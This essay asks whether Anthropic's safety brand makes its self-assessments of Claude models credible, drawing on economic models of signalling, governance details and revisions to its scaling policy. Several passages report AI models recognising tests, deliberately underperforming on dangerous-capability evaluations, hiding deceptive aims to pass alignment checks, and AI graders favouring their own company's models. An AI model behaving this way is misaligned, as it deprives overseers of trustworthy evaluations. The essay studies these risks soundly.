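# Whether a safety-branded AI developer is a more credible assessor of its own models

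## What a safety brand is, and what it means for a self-assessment to be credible

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the people running it. The company then publishes an account of what they found. Outside bodies also do some testing, but much of the work still happens inside the companies, as Kumari wrote in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026.

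A self-assessment consists of the developer's own testing and the conclusion about risk that it publishes. Customers, legislators and the public can rarely check a self-assessment, so they have to decide how far to believe it, based partly on who wrote it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has presented itself since 2021 as a company that exists because AI is dangerous. Some readers therefore trust its test results more than a rival's. Others think this gives the company more to lose by admitting that one of its models is dangerous, which would make its passing results more suspect than a rival's.

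### How a developer assesses its own model

The developer controls every stage of a self-assessment. It chooses the tests and runs them, sometimes on a special version of the model. Its staff interpret the scores and compare them with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a policy the developer also wrote calls for further precautions. For Claude, the thresholds are in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP.

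Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model at Anthropic's CB-1 threshold could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave its reasons in the model's system card, which reports the tests it ran and their results. According to that *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the company held that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty", and any error in it carries over to the judgement about Opus 5.5.

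Test scores inform such a judgement but don't settle it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses one set of scores in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the system card for Anthropic's next model. Of 16 people who used the model for a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, and he thinks most such decisions turn out well, but he called them "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

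Anthropic concedes much of this. It writes in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had passed an earlier threshold, for models that automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risk across all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board of directors normally hears of the decision afterwards, but must explicitly approve it when the argument for going ahead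 relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

Outsiders can seldom repeat any of this. Anthropic runs its internal tests on its own infrastructure and gives outside testers access through an API, which lets them send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. It offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, only to people and organisations it has vetted, so an academic would need the company's permission to rerun a weapons test on that version. Even testers with access may get different results. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 research post, described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that safety tests are hard to reproduce and that scores can shift with details as small as whether a question is multiple-choice. The public version of a Risk Report also omits whatever Anthropic has redacted for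 reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

Two evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their time) and reviews developers' risk assessments. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested Anthropic's models. But the RSP requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not judge that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report.

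### The three parts of a safety brand

A safety brand is a developer's public identity as a company that is unusually careful about danger. It consists of a stated mission, public commitments and a reputation, and a company can have one of these without the others.

The mission is the company's declared purpose. Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a safety-first company, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The company calls itself an "AI safety and research company", as the Washington Examiner noted in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, its founders told investors in a letter that the company began in large part to help the world "realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", as quoted in Boston 25 News's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include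 blowback from runaway AI*. The mission has some legal backing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company that pursues a declared public purpose alongside profit, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect members of its board, over time a majority.

Commitments are promises definite enough for someone to notice a breach. The RSP is the main one, and the schedule of Risk Reports is among its more definite terms. Anthropic has rewritten the RSP several times since 2023, and Mowshowitz doubts that the current version binds the company to much. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", because the company can change the contents at any time. If he is right, the commitments cannot be evidence of the company's character, since a reader has to trust the company before giving them any weight.

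Reputation is what other people believe about the company, and the share sale has made its commercial value easier to see. The analyst Rolfes called safety "central to its brand" in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and its business. It also said, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they will be correct.

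People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether it deserves its reputation for safety. In October 2026 a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed conduct he found hard to square with the company's mission, including the weaker promises in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with his own list, which included the delayed release of a powerful model and very strict filters on biology questions. Mowshowitz, who described the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the items on Amodei's list had come at substantial cost to the company, and also that Anthropic was "a frustrating company".

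OpenAI and Google DeepMind also assess their own models, but neither has tied its identity to safety as closely as Anthropic has, and Anthropic has published an unusual amount of its reasoning. Most of the evidence on safety brands is therefore about Anthropic. If Anthropic reports its results well, the cause might be its brand or the particular people who work there, and we can't tell which from a single company.

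### Ability, willingness and exposure

A credible assessor must be able to find danger, willing to report it, and subject to checks by others. Arguments about safety brands often fail to distinguish these conditions, although a brand could plausibly help with one and not another.

A developer's ability to assess its own models depends on its methods. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without them can miss a dangerous skill that a patient user would find. More recently, models have sometimes recognised tests and behaved differently in them. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 Risk Report that this may happen more consistently than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous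 capabilities, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Developers also use AI models to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic says these graders may favour models from their own company. A sincere mission may attract researchers who work hard on these problems, but it does not solve them.

An assessor's willingness to report accurately can be weakened without any intent to deceive. A team that wants a model to pass can rerun a disappointing test or read an ambiguous score generously. Error, bias or concealment can each lead to a false pass, which is a report that a model is acceptably safe when it is not.

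The exposure chance is the probability that outsiders discover a false pass, and it rises with their access to the model and to the developer's records. A company that expects outsiders to discover a false pass has a reason to test thoroughly and report plainly, even if it has no scruples.

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report involved all three. Filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Clubic, in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, reported that this involved about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges. The company did not know for most of a year, which is a failure of ability. The same fault had switched off the logging of alerts, so an outsider would have had little chance of discovering it either. Once Anthropic's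 staff found the gap, the company published it and raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to low but not negligible. That counts as evidence of willingness, though the admission was less damaging than it might have been, because a review of the flagged exchanges had found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic added that it now considered other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely.

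### The case against any self-assessment

Some writers hold that a developer's character matters little, because no developer can credibly assess its own product. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that the organisations that build AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products". They compare self-assessment with a company auditing its own accounts or a drug maker approving its own drugs. They grant that several developers have published careful and transparent self-evaluations, but argue that care cannot change the fact that the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity.

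The authors work with Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument still has force, and Anthropic accepts much of it. Anthropic writes in the RSP that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Its rules for choosing outside reviewers exclude any organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic, a test the company's own assessors would fail.

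But the comparison with auditing supports a weaker claim than the one Goldfarb and colleagues draw from it. Companies prepare their own accounts, and drug makers run trials of their own drugs. Auditors and regulators then examine that work and rely on much of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a similar "trust but verify" approach to AI, in which governments draw on the industry's expertise, require it to publish more, and make sure that others can independently verify its safety claims. People would still have to judge how much to believe the parts of self-assessments that nobody had verified, which at present make up most of what developers publish. A self-assessment can be much weaker evidence than an independent one and still provide some information, and how much it provides may differ between developers.

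### Credibility as a probability

Credibility here means how far a report should change the belief of a reader who cannot check it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. The reader starts with some probability that the model is dangerous. After a pass, the probability becomes

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass),

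where P(pass) counts all passes, from dangerous and safe models alike.

Take an invented population of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose that 95% of the safe models pass their developers' tests, which makes 855 passes. Suppose also that 60% of the dangerous ones pass, which adds 60. A reader who learns only that a model passed knows that it is one of 915, and that 60 of those are dangerous. The chance of danger has fallen from 10% to 6.6%. How far it falls depends on the false-pass rate, the share of dangerous models that pass:

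| False-pass rate | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 885 | 3.4% |
| 60% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 10% |

In the last row, dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, so the report is useless to the reader, however long and detailed it is.

The false-pass rate depends on both a developer's ability to find danger and its willingness to report it. Suppose a developer's tests find the danger in 50% of dangerous models, and the developer reports 80% of what it finds. Then 40% of dangerous models fail and 60% pass, so the false-pass rate is 60%. If the developer became perfectly honest but kept the same tests, the rate would drop only to 50%, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would drop to 5.5%. If its honesty stayed the same but its tests found 90% of dangers,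 those figures would drop to 28% and 3.2%. In this example, improving the tests reduces the risk more than improving honesty does, though other numbers would reverse that.

A careful company might also build fewer dangerous models to begin with. If only 50 in 1,000 were dangerous and the false-pass rate stayed at 60%, a model that passed would have a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. There would be less reason to worry about the company's models, but its reports would be no better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones, which admirers of a safety-minded developer can easily overlook.

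The dispute over credibility is about whether a safety brand lowers or raises the false-pass rate. If the mission and the reputation at stake make a developer look harder and report more plainly, the rate might fall from 60% towards 30%. If they make danger so hard to admit that staff explain away bad results, it might rise towards 80%, and readers who trusted the brand would rely most on the least informative reports.

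## Whether a safety mission gives a developer reason to report truthfully

Readers who give Anthropic's reports extra weight because of its mission rely on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.
2. To prevent one, it needs to know the truth about its own models.
3. It will therefore look hard for danger and report what it finds.
4. It will still want to prevent a catastrophe when it is larger and under more pressure.

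If all of these premises hold, Anthropic has more reason to report truthfully than a company that mainly wants to sell its models. The premise that a company must know about a danger to guard against it is hard to dispute, but the others are less certain.

### How much a report can convey when nobody can check it

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of advice from an interested party. A sender knows something that a reader does not, and sends a message about it. The reader then takes an action that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the reader cannot check the message, but each understands what the other wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ from the reader's divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

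To apply the simplest version to a developer, suppose a model's safety lies between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe), with every value equally likely. The reader wants to estimate it correctly. The developer knows the true value but wants the reader's estimate to exceed it by a fixed amount, the bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

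If the reader believed exact figures, a developer with a bias of 0.2 and a model at 0.5 would report 0.7. The reader would expect this and subtract 0.2, the developer would add more to make up for it, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Vaguer reports can survive. The largest number of messages that a reader can usefully tell apart is

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

| Bias b | Distinguishable messages | Range of safety that each message covers |
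|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a bias of 0.2, the reader estimates the model's safety at the middle of the range each message covers, which is 0.05 for the lower message and 0.55 for the upper one. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.1 wants the reader to estimate 0.3, which is equally far from both. A developer with a more dangerous model prefers the lower message, and one with a safer model prefers the upper, so neither has a reason to send the wrong one. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no such dividing point exists, and the reader learns nothing.

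A mission could help by making the bias, b, small. If Anthropic wants almost the same thing as the public, its reports can be more detailed, and at a bias of 0.01 it could send up to seven different messages. The company would benefit too. Crawford and Sobel found that, before the sender learns the truth, both sides expect to do better with the most informative set of messages that their interests allow. Even so, favourable reports remain the vaguest. At a bias of 0.05, the most favourable message covers more than half the scale, so a pass is much less precise than an admission of serious danger.

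The model also assumes that readers know b, whereas outsiders have to guess Anthropic's. Suppose they think it is 0.05 and interpret the three messages accordingly, but it is really 0.2. The developer will never send the lowest message, even about the most dangerous AI model, because the middle message always brings readers closer to the estimate the developer wants. Readers who receive the middle message will estimate the AI model's safety at 0.30, but the average safety of the AI models it is used for is 0.16. Readers would have learned more about the worst AI models if they had trusted the developer less.

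Real developers face somewhat more discipline than this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts unverifiable messages with verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. System cards contain both. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun some of the published benchmarks, but they can't check a judgement that the model falls short of CB-2. Kartik also shows that messages can become more informative when lying hurts the sender. A false pass would harm a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe, because it could help to bring one about. But outsiders can't observe sincerity either. Anthropic told investors that it had a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", according to a draft of its share-sale prospectus quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This was another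 message that they could not verify.

### The race to the top

A developer and the public can both fear a catastrophe and still want different things from a test. Anthropic hopes to raise the industry's standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, a strategy Dario Amodei calls the "race to the top". In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective" if the company practising it is at the frontier. Calvin had complained about a blunter statement from Anthropic, that "you can’t do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that statement better, but he defended the strategy.

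On this view, a passing result serves the mission because it allows Anthropic to release the model and stay close enough to the front to influence its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic thinks releasing a model would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that falling behind would add 0.3 because less careful companies would then set the pace. A company that cared only about preventing catastrophe would release the model, while a reader who thought that falling behind would add no risk would want the company to hold it back. Even without greed on either side, their disagreement works like the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model, because the company would be better off if the reader thought the AI model safer than it is.

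A developer can want to release a model without wanting to misreport it. Anthropic could admit that a model was dangerous and argue that holding it back would be worse, as its RSP allows. A developer is most tempted to slant a report when a frank one would lead customers or legislators to stop the release, or would require the company to stop it under its own rules.

The race to the top also gives Anthropic a reason to be candid. If rivals copy its testing methods, they copy any weakness it has concealed, and the industry ends up with a worse standard than it thinks it has. But that harm would come slowly and affect everyone, while a delayed release would hurt Anthropic at once. Anthropic has accepted such delays. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards, and that this probably used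 up a good part of a lead of several months. So Anthropic does not always put staying at the frontier first. Still, a company that takes this strategy seriously will feel pressure to stay there in every close decision, and a more sincere company may feel more of that pressure.

### Looking for danger and finding it

Testing takes time and money, and a company that tests to inform other people may have little reason to be thorough. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) adds this cost to Crawford and Sobel's model by making the sender pay for what it learns. Because the reader will believe only coarse reports, finer knowledge gives the sender no more influence, and the sender can get the same outcome at lower cost by studying the problem in less detail.

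That result fits a developer with a mission less well, because the sender in such a model uses knowledge only to influence the reader. Anthropic also needs detailed results to decide whether to release an AI model and which safeguards to add. A sincere mission is therefore a good reason to investigate thoroughly but a weaker reason to publish everything, since the company can use the full results itself and still give outsiders the coarse version.

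A company can also test its models carefully and still miss a danger. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection after reading the system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic published in 2025. As nostalgebraist understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer further training. If a developer repeats this until a model passes enough of the tests, the process guarantees that the released model will have passed. A deceptive model could pass by recognising the tests and hiding its aims. A model could also pass if it had learned to behave well only in the cases the tests covered.

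nostalgebraist then asked what Anthropic would have observed if the model really had been deceptive, and suspected that it would have been much the same. A company that had released a deceptive model in the honest belief that its checks were sufficient might have published a very similar system card. If so, a deceptive model would pass almost as often as a safe one, and a pass would tell readers very little. The company's good intentions make no difference here, because the imagined company has them too.

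Some of the people who wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment (the part of the system card about the model's own tendencies) replied that the description of their process was wrong in several respects. They said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests for deception. They had also examined earlier snapshots of the model, and one of them thought a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point. Another believed that the model was not faking good behaviour, because it was unable to, whatever its inclinations. He was unsure whether the assessment had missed important kinds of bad behaviour, and encouraged sceptics to look for some.

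These replies are decent evidence of willingness to report truthfully, since people who mainly wanted to reassure the public would be unlikely to volunteer that they might have missed something important. The replies are weaker evidence that the tests work, and the argument from lack of ability weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's later warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe makes nostalgebraist's question harder to dismiss.

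Yet nostalgebraist somewhat trusted Anthropic's judgement of the model, partly from using it and partly because the company seemed to have seen a lot of evidence that did not fit in the system card. One of the assessment's authors confirmed that the team had learned a lot from informal experiments, which were much harder to document than standard tests. He suggested that neutral experts might one day read the company's internal records and say whether they agreed with its conclusions. Without such a review, readers who rely on this unpublished evidence have to trust Anthropic's character, so its mission could reasonably affect how much they believe.

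### What the company's legal form adds

Customers have a similar problem whenever they cannot judge what they are paying for. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this problem to explain why nonprofits exist. Someone who pays an organisation to feed people abroad never sees the food arrive, so a business could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit could deliver less too, but the law forbids it to distribute its profits to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint. Because those people have less to gain from cheating, donors and customers have more reason to trust them.

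The quality of a safety test is hidden in much the same way, but Anthropic's owners can profit from the company. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The status may well protect directors who put safety ahead of profit. But Hansmann's argument depends on limiting what the people in control can gain, and a duty to balance several interests doesn't limit that.

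Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held between 241 and 245 million shares in September 2026, including options and similar rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). That would leave each of them about $4 billion. The pledge works a little like Hansmann's constraint, since it limits what the founders can keep. But they still have a reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for the causes they support.

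Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it decided that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders or align their incentives with the public's.

The Trust resembles Hansmann's nonprofit more closely than Anthropic does, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust owns a single Class T share, which has no financial value to it but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

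Hansmann's reasoning gives outsiders some grounds to trust the trustees, but the trustees do not write the reports. They choose directors, who oversee the executives, who decide whether the staff's assessment of a model is adequate. Each step makes the trustees' lack of a financial interest less relevant to the published result.

Trustees would also need to be able to recognise a poor assessment. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees were former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In his review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz thought the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members,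 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Such people can ask whether the staff followed a sound process, but they may have to take the staff's word for what the results mean.

### Whether the mission will last

OpenAI's history is the main reason to doubt that a mission will survive commercial success. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the subsidiary capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

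A year later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

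OpenAI still says its mission is to make sure AI benefits all of humanity. But it removed the limit on investors' profits when it needed their money, and the board found in 2023 that its formal power over the chief executive was of little use when the staff opposed it. Hansmann's constraint, which covered the whole organisation in 2015, now covers only the nonprofit. These events show that a founding purpose and a structure built to protect it can give way within ten years, though they don't show that OpenAI's safety tests became less truthful. Anthropic may face similar pressure, because it needs computing power on a similar scale.

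Anthropic's founders knew this danger from experience, since they had left OpenAI while its nonprofit board was still in control. The structure described in Anthropic's S-1 gives outside investors very little power to change the company's course. The Trust elects most of the directors. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The seven co-founders own that share through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote.

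The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts of the prospectus and found that the founder share was added after the first, which left control with the Trust. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg explained, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL described as an old defence against hostile takeovers. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) noted that public shareholders could outvote neither the founders nor the Trust. Shareholders who wanted faster releases and lighter testing would have no way to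 vote for them.

It is harder to tell how well the Trust could resist the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Shortly before the sale, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust. But the agreement that governs the Trust was not public, and loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. The Trust had four of the seven board seats, but one was vacant at the time. Until the Trust filled it, its three directors could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

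These arrangements protect the mission much better from investors than from the founders, who can reinterpret it over time. They also preserve the founders' belief that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier, so the mission and the bias in the company's reports could both last for decades.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He wrote that the company would pace its training and releases and take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz had been less hopeful after reading the prospectus, and thought that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Even if Amodei keeps his promise, Anthropic will decide when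 it is confident enough, based largely on its own tests.

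## Whether public commitments make the results more trustworthy

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is too vague for anyone to tell whether Anthropic has broken it. More specific commitments could make a developer's results more credible by binding it to run certain tests, publish its findings or stop work on a dangerous model, even when it would rather not. They could also serve as a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would find it too burdensome.

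A binding rule helps readers most when it covers the testing itself. If a company has committed in advance to specific tests and publication dates, its staff have less freedom to rerun a disappointing test or leave it out. A promise to pause after a bad result makes the result more important but not more accurate.

### What a sacrifice can show

Michael Spence introduced economists to costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if it teaches nothing useful, because less able workers find it harder to earn. A developer that gives up revenue for safety could show its sincerity in the same way.

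Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost any company 5 in lost sales. A sincere company values the harm it prevents at 3, so its net loss is 2, while an insincere company loses the full 5. If being believed is worth 4 to either company, the sincere one gains 2 by delaying and the insincere one would lose 1. Only the sincere company delays, so readers can infer from a delay that the company is sincere. If being believed is worth 6, the sincere company gains 4 and the insincere one gains 1, so both delay and readers can't use the delay to distinguish them.

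The delay is informative only when being believed is worth between 2 and 5. A reputation for safety probably becomes more valuable as a company grows, so a sacrifice that would have distinguished Anthropic in 2021 might be profitable for any developer about to sell shares. But a larger company also loses more revenue from a delay, and we can't determine from the example which effect is stronger.

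Promises are easy to make but hard to keep when they conflict with a company's commercial interest. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was therefore a weak signal until the company had a model that required it to either pause or break its word. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it said it had faced that choice.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy has changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy this way. Anthropic later explained that the promise took an "if-then" form. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

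The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company loosened many of the details over the next two years. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a threshold for stricter safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. It also replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests rather than better ones.

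In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its next level to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that too few employees could do this to affect the risk much. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

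Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the central pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

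Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning resembled its case for the race to the top.

Anthropic's policy still includes a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, delaying if necessary. It makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards,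 which is the situation it gave as its reason for the change. In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still thought it had broken them and that people had relied on them when making important decisions. He thought this made later promises from Anthropic and other developers harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. A company with good intentions might well correct that mistake. But readers who had treated the pledge as a reason to believe Anthropic's results had relied on a commitment that the company could withdraw when circumstances changed.

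### The thresholds for AI research and biological weapons

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other:

| Date | What would count as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the scaling of AI |
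| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as faster growth in AI's overall capabilities and not as more productive researchers |
| July 2026 | A model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in a way that suggests further acceleration |

The April definition is the more demanding of the two readings, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold increase.

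In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Suppose AI tools tripled the pace of research while other difficulties cut it to a third. The overall pace would stay the same, and this part of the threshold would not apply. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress would not accelerate if the two effects kept offsetting each other.

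That is a reasonable definition of self-improvement, but it also determines when other commitments apply. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses this threshold. With a more demanding threshold, the company's conditional promises to delay apply later, and so does any requirement for a full outside review.

The third version also has no equivalent of the lower 2025 threshold, which covered automating entry-level research. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below that threshold but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already decided to publish sabotage risk reports for its more capable models, so it did much of this work without declaring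 that the model had crossed the threshold. Because it volunteered to do this, it seems unlikely that Anthropic was looking for an excuse to do less.

Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold to models that could replace scarce specialists, but also broadened it by lowering the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19 or worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz called the replacement of specialists a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one. A model might help a team in some other way and stay below the threshold.

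### When a company judges and amends its own rules

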